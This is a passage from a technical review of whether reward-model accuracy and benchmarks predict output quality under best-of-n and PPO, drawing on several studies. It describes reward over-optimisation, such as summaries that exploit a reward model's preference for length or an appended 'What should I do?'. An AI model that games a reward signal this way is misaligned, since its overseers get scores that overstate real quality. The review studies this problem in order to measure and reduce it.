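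They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the language model too, and optimised it against each reward model with best-of-1,280 sampling and with PPO without a KL penalty. The prompts were the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs for testing reward models. They also used its response pairs to measure each proxy's accuracy, counting a pair as correct if the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response.

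Wen and colleagues measured output quality by dividing the rise in gold score from optimising the proxy by the rise from optimising the gold model with the same settings. If optimising the proxy adds 1.5 points and optimising the gold model adds 2, the result is 0.75. They use this ratio as their estimate of "policy regret", but a higher value is better because the ratio is the share of the possible gain that the proxy achieves.

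| Relationship between accuracy and share of gain | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation (ranks only) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation (order of each pair) | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.66 means that, of two proxies picked at random, the more accurate one gave the better output about 83% of the time. For PPO the figure is 73%. The last row shows how close the most accurate proxy came to being the best choice. It would be 1 if that proxy always gave the best output, 0.5 if it always came second, and about 0.31 if its rank among the nine were random.

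Wen and colleagues call this a weak positive correlation, which seems too pessimistic for best-of-n. They are right that accuracy leaves a lot unexplained, since proxies with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different output. The strength of a correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ in accuracy. Under best-of-n, the correlation was much lower when they varied the amount of training data than when they varied the size of the reward model. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy.

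They expected best-of-n to be more predictable than PPO because it makes a more limited and stable change to the output. To see whether limiting PPO would help, they added KL penalties of different strengths. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, then fell slightly to 0.63 at 0.1. However, the most accurate proxy became less likely to give the best output, and its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38.

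Some of these differences may be noise. The main experiment also used PPO without a penalty and the same reward models, but its Spearman correlation was 0.61, not 0.48. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent observations would.

### Which test pairs predict the output

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on the responses in the test set. The best test might use responses from the language model that the reward model will guide. Wen and colleagues built test sets from four language models' responses and compared them with the original RewardBench pairs, which come from many models.

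| Source of test responses | Spearman, best-of-n | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the model being optimised) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The language model's own responses gave the best prediction for PPO and the worst for best-of-n. Results varied by about 0.03 to 0.05 between repeated test sets, so most gaps between individual models are too small to interpret.

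The quality of the responses in each pair mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the better response came from the middle of the gold ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it was most informative when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the output further towards high-scoring responses, so mistakes about those responses do more damage. This makes sense for PPO, but best-of-1,280 also returns only the highest-scoring response from a large pool, so mistakes near the top should matter there too.

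How well accuracy predicts gain also depends on the prompts used to measure accuracy. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of gain, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. For PPO on mathematics prompts, the correlation with mathematics accuracy was only 0.15. This may be because PPO trains one model on all the prompts together, so a reward model's mistakes on one kind of prompt can change the trained model's behaviour on another. Best-of-n avoids this because it selects a response to each prompt separately.

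Accuracy predicted the share of gain slightly better when it was measured with more responses per prompt. With two responses per prompt, the Spearman correlation was 0.635 for best-of-n and 0.642 for PPO. With five responses, and accuracy measured on all ten possible pairs, it was 0.656 and 0.671. The best of the other ranking measures tested reached 0.677 and 0.688. These increases in correlation are about as large as the variation between test sets.

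Five responses take more work to collect and compare than two, so Wen and colleagues also compared test sets with the same total number of responses. Having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who made more mistakes when two responses were close in quality. Extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO.

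They also tested calibration, which is how well the size of the gap between two responses' scores matches the chance that the reward model ranked them correctly. Calibration barely correlated with output quality (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

### Equal accuracy, unequal over-optimisation

If a reward model's only errors were independent, normally distributed noise, and true rewards were also normal, its accuracy would determine how much of any gain in proxy reward is real. Wen and colleagues calculate this relationship numerically, but it also has a simple formula. If $A$ is the pairwise accuracy on independent draws from the base model, the real part of the gain is

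$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(A - \tfrac12)\big)$$

Only about 10% of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, compared with half at 75%, as for reward model B earlier, and about 90% at 90% accuracy. If all reward models behaved like this, the most accurate one would always be the best choice for best-of-n.

In the experiments, some proxies fell well off this curve. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n drew more samples. With a gold model trained on 15% flipped labels, the score dropped noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. Random label flips therefore do more than add random noise to a reward model's scores. The model learns from the flipped labels, and its mistakes may end up concentrated on particular kinds of response.

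### Why the spread of scores affects training

The proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model slowly rests on reward variance, the variance of the proxy reward over the language model's own responses to a prompt:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(\hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[\hat r(y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance of the reward scores equals half the average squared score gap between two responses drawn at random. Accuracy does not depend on the size of these gaps, so neither variance nor accuracy determines the other.

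They prove that the time it takes training to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

$$c \cdot V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is now averaged over the training prompts for the starting model. The factor $c$ depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response, and how strongly the model's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The bound holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold.

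Razin and colleagues first prove that the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to update the parameters, shrinks as the variance falls. Training could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly after a slow start. They then show that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so the gradient stays small for a long time. They describe the objective as a flat landscape.

In an invented example, a base model gives the correct answer to a question 20% of the time and the same wrong answer almost all the rest of the time. It almost never gives any of the eight other wrong answers. Reward model P ranks all ten answers correctly, scoring the correct answer 1.00 and the common wrong answer 0.98, and spreading the other eight between 0.9 and −1. Reward model Q scores the correct answer 1, the common wrong answer 0, and the other eight below 0, in the reverse of their true order.

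| | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all 45 pairs of answers | 100% | 38% |
| Reward variance | 0.000064 | 0.16 |
| Relative training time | 50 | 1 |
| Best-of-10: chance of returning the correct answer | 89% | 89% |

The training times assume very small steps, exact gradients, no KL penalty and a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. Under these assumptions, training increases the chance of the correct answer at a rate proportional to the difference in reward between it and the common wrong answer. That difference is 50 times larger under Q. Q's mistakes do no harm because they are only about answers the base model doesn't give.

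Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not how far apart they are. Both reward models rank the correct answer first, so best-of-n returns it with either model whenever at least one of the ten draws is correct. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Their argument against relying on accuracy therefore applies only to training by gradient steps, and it differs from the earlier problem with reward model A.

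Multiplying P's scores by 50 would make training as fast as with Q, so the difference in speed is partly a matter of scale. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale in their experiments. But setting that scale over a broad set of responses would not help P, because its scores already span their whole range. Speeding up training with P would require rescaling the scores for the base model's own responses to each prompt.

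### Training with a less accurate reward model

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the gold model and relabelled comparisons from the UltraFeedback preference dataset with it. They trained five proxies, varying the share of training prompts whose response pairs came from the language model. The rest kept their original UltraFeedback responses, which came from other models. They made a sixth proxy by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order.

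| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

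The researchers trained the language model three times with each reward model, making six passes over the prompts with the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO. The squeezed version of the gold model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Even the unmodified gold model raised it more slowly than one of the proxies over the first couple of passes. Training directly on the quality you want can therefore be worse, for a while, than training on an imperfect estimate of it.

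After one pass, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold score. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94, presumably because variance determines how fast the proxy reward rises and accuracy determines how much of that rise carries over to the gold score.

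The negative correlations are not evidence that accuracy does harm, because they come from a handful of reward models, including the squeezed one, which Razin and colleagues built to be perfectly accurate and slow. They note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. The five ordinary proxies rank in exactly the same order by variance as by accuracy on the language model's own responses, so those five alone can't show which property matters. The evidence that variance and accuracy don't always rise together comes from the squeezed model and the gold model.

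The five proxies show that accuracy can mislead when it is measured on responses the language model didn't write. The proxy with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the language model's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that such proxies trained the model poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Wen's group saw no consistent benefit from testing on the language model's own responses, but its proxies differed only in label noise. Razin's proxies were trained on different kinds of response, so their accuracy depended much more on where the test pairs came from.

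The advantage of a high-variance proxy can also be temporary. With enough training, the gold score levels off sooner under a proxy than under the gold model, and may fall. More accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting model. Developers might therefore prefer different reward models for short and long training runs.

The training algorithm may also matter. Razin and colleagues tested the squeezed model with RLOO. GRPO, another common algorithm, rescales scores within each group of responses to the same prompt, which should offset a uniformly small gap like the one in reward model P. It is therefore unclear how much of the squeezed model's disadvantage would remain under GRPO.

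### Different reward models for different language models

The same reward model can give scores with high variance to one language model's responses and scores with low variance to another's. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first, while another gives a high score only to the second. If a language model practically never produces the second answer, the second reward model gives nearly all its responses the same score, so training hardly changes the language model. The same happens with the first reward model if a language model produces the second answer but not the first. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that the best reward model can differ between language models, even if the language models start with the same average true reward.

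In one experiment, several Pythia and Llama-3.2 language models were trained with four public reward models. The reward model that raised the gold score most differed between language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise correspondingly. The most accurate reward model did not always raise the gold score most either.

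This experiment is more realistic than the one with the squeezed scores, because developers use reward models like these. But it is harder to interpret, because the four models differ in size, training data and base model as well as in accuracy and variance. Both experiments measure quality by ArmoRM's scores rather than human judgment.

### Verifiers that miss a known share of wrong programs

Code allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can remove tests until a verifier accepts a chosen share of the wrong programs. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) did this with LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The experiment used 28 problems that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solves in some attempts but fewer than 70%.

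For each problem, they drew 512 programs from the model and used the full set of tests to identify the correct ones. They then looked for small subsets of tests that rejected about 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs. To have more tests to choose from, they had the model write extra inputs and ran the correct programs on them. They discarded any input on which the correct programs disagreed, so all the correct programs in the sample pass every verifier and only the false-positive rate changes. Most verifiers needed only one or two tests per problem, compared with about 40 in the full set.

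The verifier accepts or rejects each of eight submitted programs. The score is the share of accepted programs that are correct, or zero if the verifier accepts none. Yoshiyama and colleagues list solve rates for each problem, and these rates give the expected score if the eight submissions are ordinary samples from the base model.

| Wrong programs rejected | Pairwise accuracy (ties count half) | Expected score |
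|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 27% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 31% |
| 50% | 75% | 37% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 47% |
| 100% | 100% | 66% |

The score rises at every step, and by more each time. Rejecting the first quarter of the wrong programs adds about 4 points, while rejecting the last quarter adds 19. On a problem where most programs are wrong, many wrong ones remain even after a verifier has removed half of them. The score in the last row is only 66% because on the harder problems all eight programs are often wrong.

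Yoshiyama and colleagues tested rejection sampling, majority voting among the accepted programs, and ACE, a method that uses the verifier's output to revise the model's instructions. All three did worse as the verifier weakened. Drawing more programs for rejection sampling helped mainly when the verifier was strong, as the false-positive limit predicts.

The paper's own method, test-time self-play, doesn't use the verifier during training. For each problem, one copy of the model writes simpler practice problems with solutions, and another copy trains on them. The method creates tests for each practice problem by running its solution, so it doesn't need a reliable test for the original problem. Its scores were roughly the same at every verifier strength, and with no verifier it improved accuracy by 35 percentage points. A weak verifier therefore limits the methods that rely on it, but developers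 may still be able to improve the generator in other ways.

Self-play needs a base model that already solves the problem reasonably often. On the nine problems that Qwen3-8B solved at most 10% of the time, self-play gave almost no gain. With the strongest verifiers, it did slightly worse on these problems than sampling from the unmodified model, because a strong verifier can pick out a rare correct program among those samples.

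### How far accuracy can guide the choice

A more accurate reward model reliably gives better output when the models being compared make the same kind of mistake at different rates. The code verifiers nearly meet this condition, because they all accept every correct program and differ only in how many wrong ones they accept. The reward models with flipped labels are further from meeting it, and the more accurate of two proxies gave worse output about one time in six under best-of-n and one time in four under PPO.

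Those error rates cover all pairs of proxies, including pairs with very different accuracy. A developer usually has to choose between reward models with similar accuracy, where accuracy is a weaker guide. The developer can still use it to rule out clearly bad reward models with little compute. For reinforcement learning, the developer could then test the remaining ones on responses from the language model to be trained, measuring both how accurately each ranks the responses and how widely it spreads its scores. The best choice may still depend on how long the training lasts, so a reward model that does better in a short trial run could do worse in the full one.

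## Whether reward-model benchmarks predict the quality of the output

Most of the experiments so far used reward models that researchers had trained or altered for the purpose. A developer is more likely to choose a published reward model based on its accuracy on a public benchmark. To test whether this works, researchers score many reward models on the benchmark, use each one for best-of-n or to train the same language model, and correlate the benchmark scores with output quality.

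If benchmark scores correlate highly with output quality, the benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model, at least for similar uses. The correlation doesn't show that raising a reward model's accuracy would improve the output, because published reward models also differ in size, training data and starting model. A reward model built on a stronger language model may score higher on the benchmark and also lead to better output for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

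### Nine reward models judged by human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgments to measure output quality. They took nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench, the first widely used reward-model benchmark. They then used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the preferred response, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. They trained nine copies of the language model with DPO, each on the pairs from a different reward model.

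Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, voted on these nine models and a few untrained ones over six days in September 2024. The researchers turned the 12,190 votes into ratings, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from wrong ones on five standard benchmarks.

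| Reward model used for training | Arena rating | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% |
| None (untrained) | 1178 | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% |
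| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

The choice of reward model affected the results modestly. The best and worst results were 44 points apart, which on the usual Elo scale means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Training with four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, gave no measurable improvement over no training.

Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements would have predicted these ratings. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes between 20 well-known language models, and they reported a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark overall and the ratings. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with the ratings. A reward model can rank language models correctly while making many mistakes on individual answers, because the mistakes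 average out. Those mistakes still do harm in DPO, which trains on the individual choices.

A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, such as coding or difficult prompts, predicted the rating better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the language model can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% interval for a coefficient of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it doesn't account for comparing many measurements and reporting the best. Removing one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, from the table above lowers the correlation between correctness and rating from about 0.6 to about 0.3. Some of the researchers had also developed the Athene models, although voters did not see which model they were judging until after they voted.

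### The first RewardBench and its successors

Frick and colleagues found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human ratings. They had chosen all nine reward models for their high RewardBench scores, so the result shows only that, among leading reward models, a higher score was not a reason to expect better output. The benchmark may still distinguish good reward models from terrible ones.

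One likely cause is that developers tuned their reward models to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on the old benchmark with scores on a new one that uses mostly unpublished prompts. The scores agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the researchers' own, which the researchers take as a possible sign of tuning. They describe the Skywork training data as curated to produce very high scores on existing benchmarks, and neither Skywork reward model in the table above improved on the untrained language model.

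Another possible cause is that RewardBench often pairs a better response from a strong language model with a worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed this shortcut by having GPT-4o write both responses and adding a subtle error to one. Each response also had a concise, a detailed and a formatted version. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. When the wrong response had the more attractive style, the reward model with the highest overall score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right only 46.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

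Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and the performance of language models trained with PPO on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation for RewardBench was 0.21. Both figures come from only four reward models, trained from the same starting model on different preference data. The reported p-values, 0.07 and 0.51, are consistent with a sample of twelve, which would mean counting each reward model once for each kind of task. Those twelve points are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the p-values imply. The researchers also used a different accuracy measure for code than for mathematics and safety, and with only four reward models that choice could easily change the correlation. For best-of-n, they plotted the gain in accuracy on code and mathematics problems against RM-Bench accuracy and saw a rising trend, but gave no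 coefficient.

### Best-of-n with 113 reward models

The largest study of this kind is RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts, most of which come with one good response and three bad ones. The reward model must score the good one highest, so guessing gets 25% instead of the 50% it would get with two responses. A small set of prompts has several valid answers. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions, and staying on topic.

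Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models. For each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, code, reasoning, knowledge and chat, they drew 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had not yet received preference training. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest. A reward model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it selected. The 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models are treated as independent, but many of them share a starting model or training data.

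The benchmark's factual-accuracy part had the highest correlation with overall output quality, and its mathematics part predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. The benchmark was worse at predicting results on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Results on these two tests were also only weakly related to results on the others.

The high correlation depends partly on the choice of language model. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but these got so many of the test questions right that all 16 responses were often equally good. The choice of reward model then made little difference, and results on one test no longer predicted results on another, so they switched to the weaker model. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies when the candidates vary a lot in quality.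 The benchmark is likely to be less informative for best-of-n with a stronger model on tasks it usually gets right.

### Why PPO scores hardly differed

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 of their own reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1. In the table, "matched" reward models are those trained from a Tulu model on preference data covering the same kinds of prompt as the PPO run. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

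| Group of reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, reasonable quality | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, deliberately trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Started from Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

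The nine reasonable reward models differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but their PPO results differ by only 1.2 points. Chance could account for much of that 1.2-point gap, because two of the nine have the same listed training settings and nearly the same benchmark score, yet their PPO results are 0.8 points apart.

Calculated from the individual scores, the benchmark's correlation across all 17 reward models is 0.72 with PPO results and 0.92 with best-of-n results. Leaving out the worst reward model, which scores 6.1 on the benchmark, lowers the PPO correlation to 0.21 but the best-of-n correlation only to 0.87. Among the nine reasonable matched models, the correlation is −0.26 for PPO and 0.72 for best-of-n, though with so few models the PPO correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

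A different benchmark would not have predicted the PPO results better. Malik and colleagues scored the same 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the benchmark by Frick's group, and the overall scores on these benchmarks correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 or more. Accuracy on human votes, the best predictor in Frick's experiment, has a correlation of only about 0.12 with PPO results among the nine reasonable models.

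PPO may be less sensitive because it needs only a roughly correct direction of improvement, averaged over many prompts, while best-of-n depends on the reward model's top choice every time. The way the researchers measured PPO may also hide differences between reward models. They reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so a decline late in training did not affect the reported result. If one reasonable reward model is worse than another mainly because it leads to more over-optimisation, this measure would mostly miss the difference.

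Benchmark scores still identified the reward models to avoid. All three reward models trained on flipped preferences gave worse PPO results than the nine reasonable ones, and the worst of the three lowered the language model's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

### Matching the reward model to the language model

The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest scores in the table, and they also did best of all 17 in best-of-n. But with PPO, they raised the language model's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the nine reasonable matched models. Choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have given the best result for best-of-n but the third worst for PPO.

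Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same line of models as the language model in training. They report a smaller loss when the reward model's training prompts differ from those used for PPO. (They describe both kinds of mismatched reward model as strong in best-of-n, but this is true only of the Llama-based ones. The two with different prompts did worse in best-of-n than eight of the nine reasonable matched models.)

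The best-of-n results show that the Llama-based reward models could recognise good responses from the Tulu model, which also generated the 16 candidates in those tests. The problem appeared only when training changed the responses. The mismatch was also quite small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the same Llama base model. The PPO experiments did not test reward models from unrelated families because, for technical reasons, they included only reward models that split text into tokens in the same way as the Tulu model.

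Malik and colleagues didn't establish why the match matters. They found that reward models slightly favour text from their own starting model, so a Llama-based reward model might push a Tulu model towards a different style without improving its answers. The spread of scores, which Razin's group showed can determine how fast training works, might also differ between matched and mismatched reward models. The strength of the KL penalty might also explain the gap, because the same penalty restrains training more when a reward model's scores are closer together. The gap remained when the researchers reduced the penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325, but that is a narrow range.

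This evidence comes from one language model, and the three reward models that don't share its starting point are all based on Llama. Something else about those three could explain the result. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both groups of reward models would be a good test, because the Llama-based ones should then do better if a shared starting point is what matters.

Frick's results don't show the same pattern. The language model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, gave the third-best result, while Skywork's Llama-3.1-8B reward model gave no improvement. But that experiment used the reward models only to choose among responses the language model had already written, as in best-of-n. The two studies are consistent if a mismatch does little harm when the reward model selects from a fixed set of responses, and more harm when it keeps scoring new ones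 as the language model changes.

Malik and colleagues advise developers using PPO to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model, instead of downloading the reward model. This is more expensive and loses much of the convenience of a public ranking.

### A ranking of six reward models

Other studies used far fewer reward models. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,830 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair are good in general, but only one meets a particular user's needs. They say that a reward model's accuracy on this benchmark correlates strongly with output quality. They tested this by using six reward models with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. A larger language model judged how well the responses met each user's criteria.

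| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | | 0.136 | 0.136 |

Across six reward models, the Spearman correlation between accuracy on the new benchmark and output quality is 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. A random ordering of the models would do at least as well about a third of the time for best-of-n and a quarter of the time for PPO. The two older personalised benchmarks that the researchers tested had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but six reward models are too few to show that the new benchmark is better.

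Ma and colleagues also report a much more impressive figure of about 0.92 for both methods. This is the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. By their formula, any ranking of six that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. So the 0.92 mostly reflects InternLM2-7B coming first in every column. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs per topic, with a margin of error of around 3 points. This makes the individual accuracies reliable, but the rankings still compare only six reward models.

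Nearly all the disagreement comes from InternLM2-1.8B, which had by far the lowest accuracy but gave the second-best output with both methods. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 for best-of-n and 0.90 for PPO. Excluding it isn't justified, though, because a developer using the benchmark would have rejected this model first.

All six reward models improved the output in best-of-n, but two made it worse in PPO, which Ma and colleagues ran without a KL penalty. The PPO results also show that a reward model doesn't have to come from the same family as the language model to be useful. None of the six comes from the Qwen family, but the best one more than doubled the Qwen model's score.

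### Why correlations shrink

The number of reward models tested explains part of the variation between studies. A coefficient calculated from four, six or nine reward models can change greatly if one of them changes. Using more prompts doesn't solve this, and adding near-copies of the same reward model helps only a little.

A narrow range of benchmark scores also lowers the correlation, as Wen's group suspected had happened in some of its own results. To see by how much, suppose the relationship is linear, with the same amount of scatter everywhere, and a large group of reward models shows a correlation of $r$. In a subgroup whose benchmark scores have only a fraction $u$ of the full group's standard deviation, the expected correlation is

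$$\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.87$ and $u = \tfrac13$, this gives 0.51. The nine reasonable reward models in the PPO experiment have about a third of the spread of all 17, so a much lower correlation among them is unsurprising. Including a few terrible reward models raises the correlation and can make a benchmark look more useful than it is for choosing among good ones. Frick's group deliberately chose reward models that would be hard to tell apart, while Malik's group included a wide range of quality, so we can't conclude from 0.77 and 0.87 that either benchmark is the better guide.

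The responses in a benchmark may also differ from those the reward model will have to judge. In Personalized RewardBench, Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in every pair, but the reward models then had to choose among answers from a far less capable language model with half a billion parameters. How well a reward model compares two fluent answers may be a weak guide to how well it judges answers that are often poor. Frick and colleagues reduced this problem in the part of their benchmark that tests correctness by drawing 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model, so the reward model compares answers from the same source, as in best-of-n.

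Finally, average accuracy can hide errors among the highest-scored responses. Reward model A, described earlier, gave its top scores to the worthless 1% of responses. On a benchmark that required scoring a good response above three others drawn from the same language model, A would fail only about 3% of the time, but best-of-100 using A would return a worthless response 63% of the time.

Developers can look for this kind of failure directly when a program can check the answers to a task. Frick and colleagues plotted how often each reward model's top choice was correct as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. On MBPP+, many reward models got worse as they had more programs to choose from. The highest point on such a curve and its value at 32 candidates did not predict the human ratings well. Frick and colleagues think these measures may be more useful for training methods with a greater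 risk of over-optimisation than DPO.

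## Evidence from human judges and deployed models

For open-ended tasks, most of the evidence so far relies on another model to measure output quality. Human judges have also assessed optimised summaries, long answers to questions, and translations.

### Summaries that got worse under heavy optimisation

The clearest human evidence of a peak comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which predates the synthetic experiments. The researchers trained language models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They used PPO with a KL penalty, and reward models trained on paid labellers' choices between summaries.

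To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, the researchers trained a range of language models against the same one, varying the strength of the penalty. Labellers compared each model's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference. One of the heavily optimised models had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point.

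This PPO curve comes from an early version of the reward model. The researchers later added more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from language models trained against that version, which should have made the same weaknesses harder to exploit. The final reward models may therefore withstand more optimisation than the early one.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws, which gives a KL of at most 6.6 nats. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked with fewer draws than it did with any of the reward models. The peak was also much lower, and quality then seemed to fall much faster. When best-of-n and PPO had the same average proxy reward, labellers judged their summaries about equally good, even though PPO had moved much further in KL.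 Gao's group later saw a similar pattern with its gold model.

Some of the reward models' errors are easy to exploit, because a language model can learn to add words or a stock question long before it learns to write a better summary. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model and a separate group of people both preferred the new version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 63–66% (the paper gives two figures). The smaller reward model also tended to give a higher score to a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice.

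Even so, labellers preferred the output of the main models, which the researchers had optimised less heavily. Labellers chose the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries over the post authors' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, partly because its summaries were longer, but labellers still preferred them about 65% of the time after a statistical correction for length.

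### Answers chosen from up to 64 attempts

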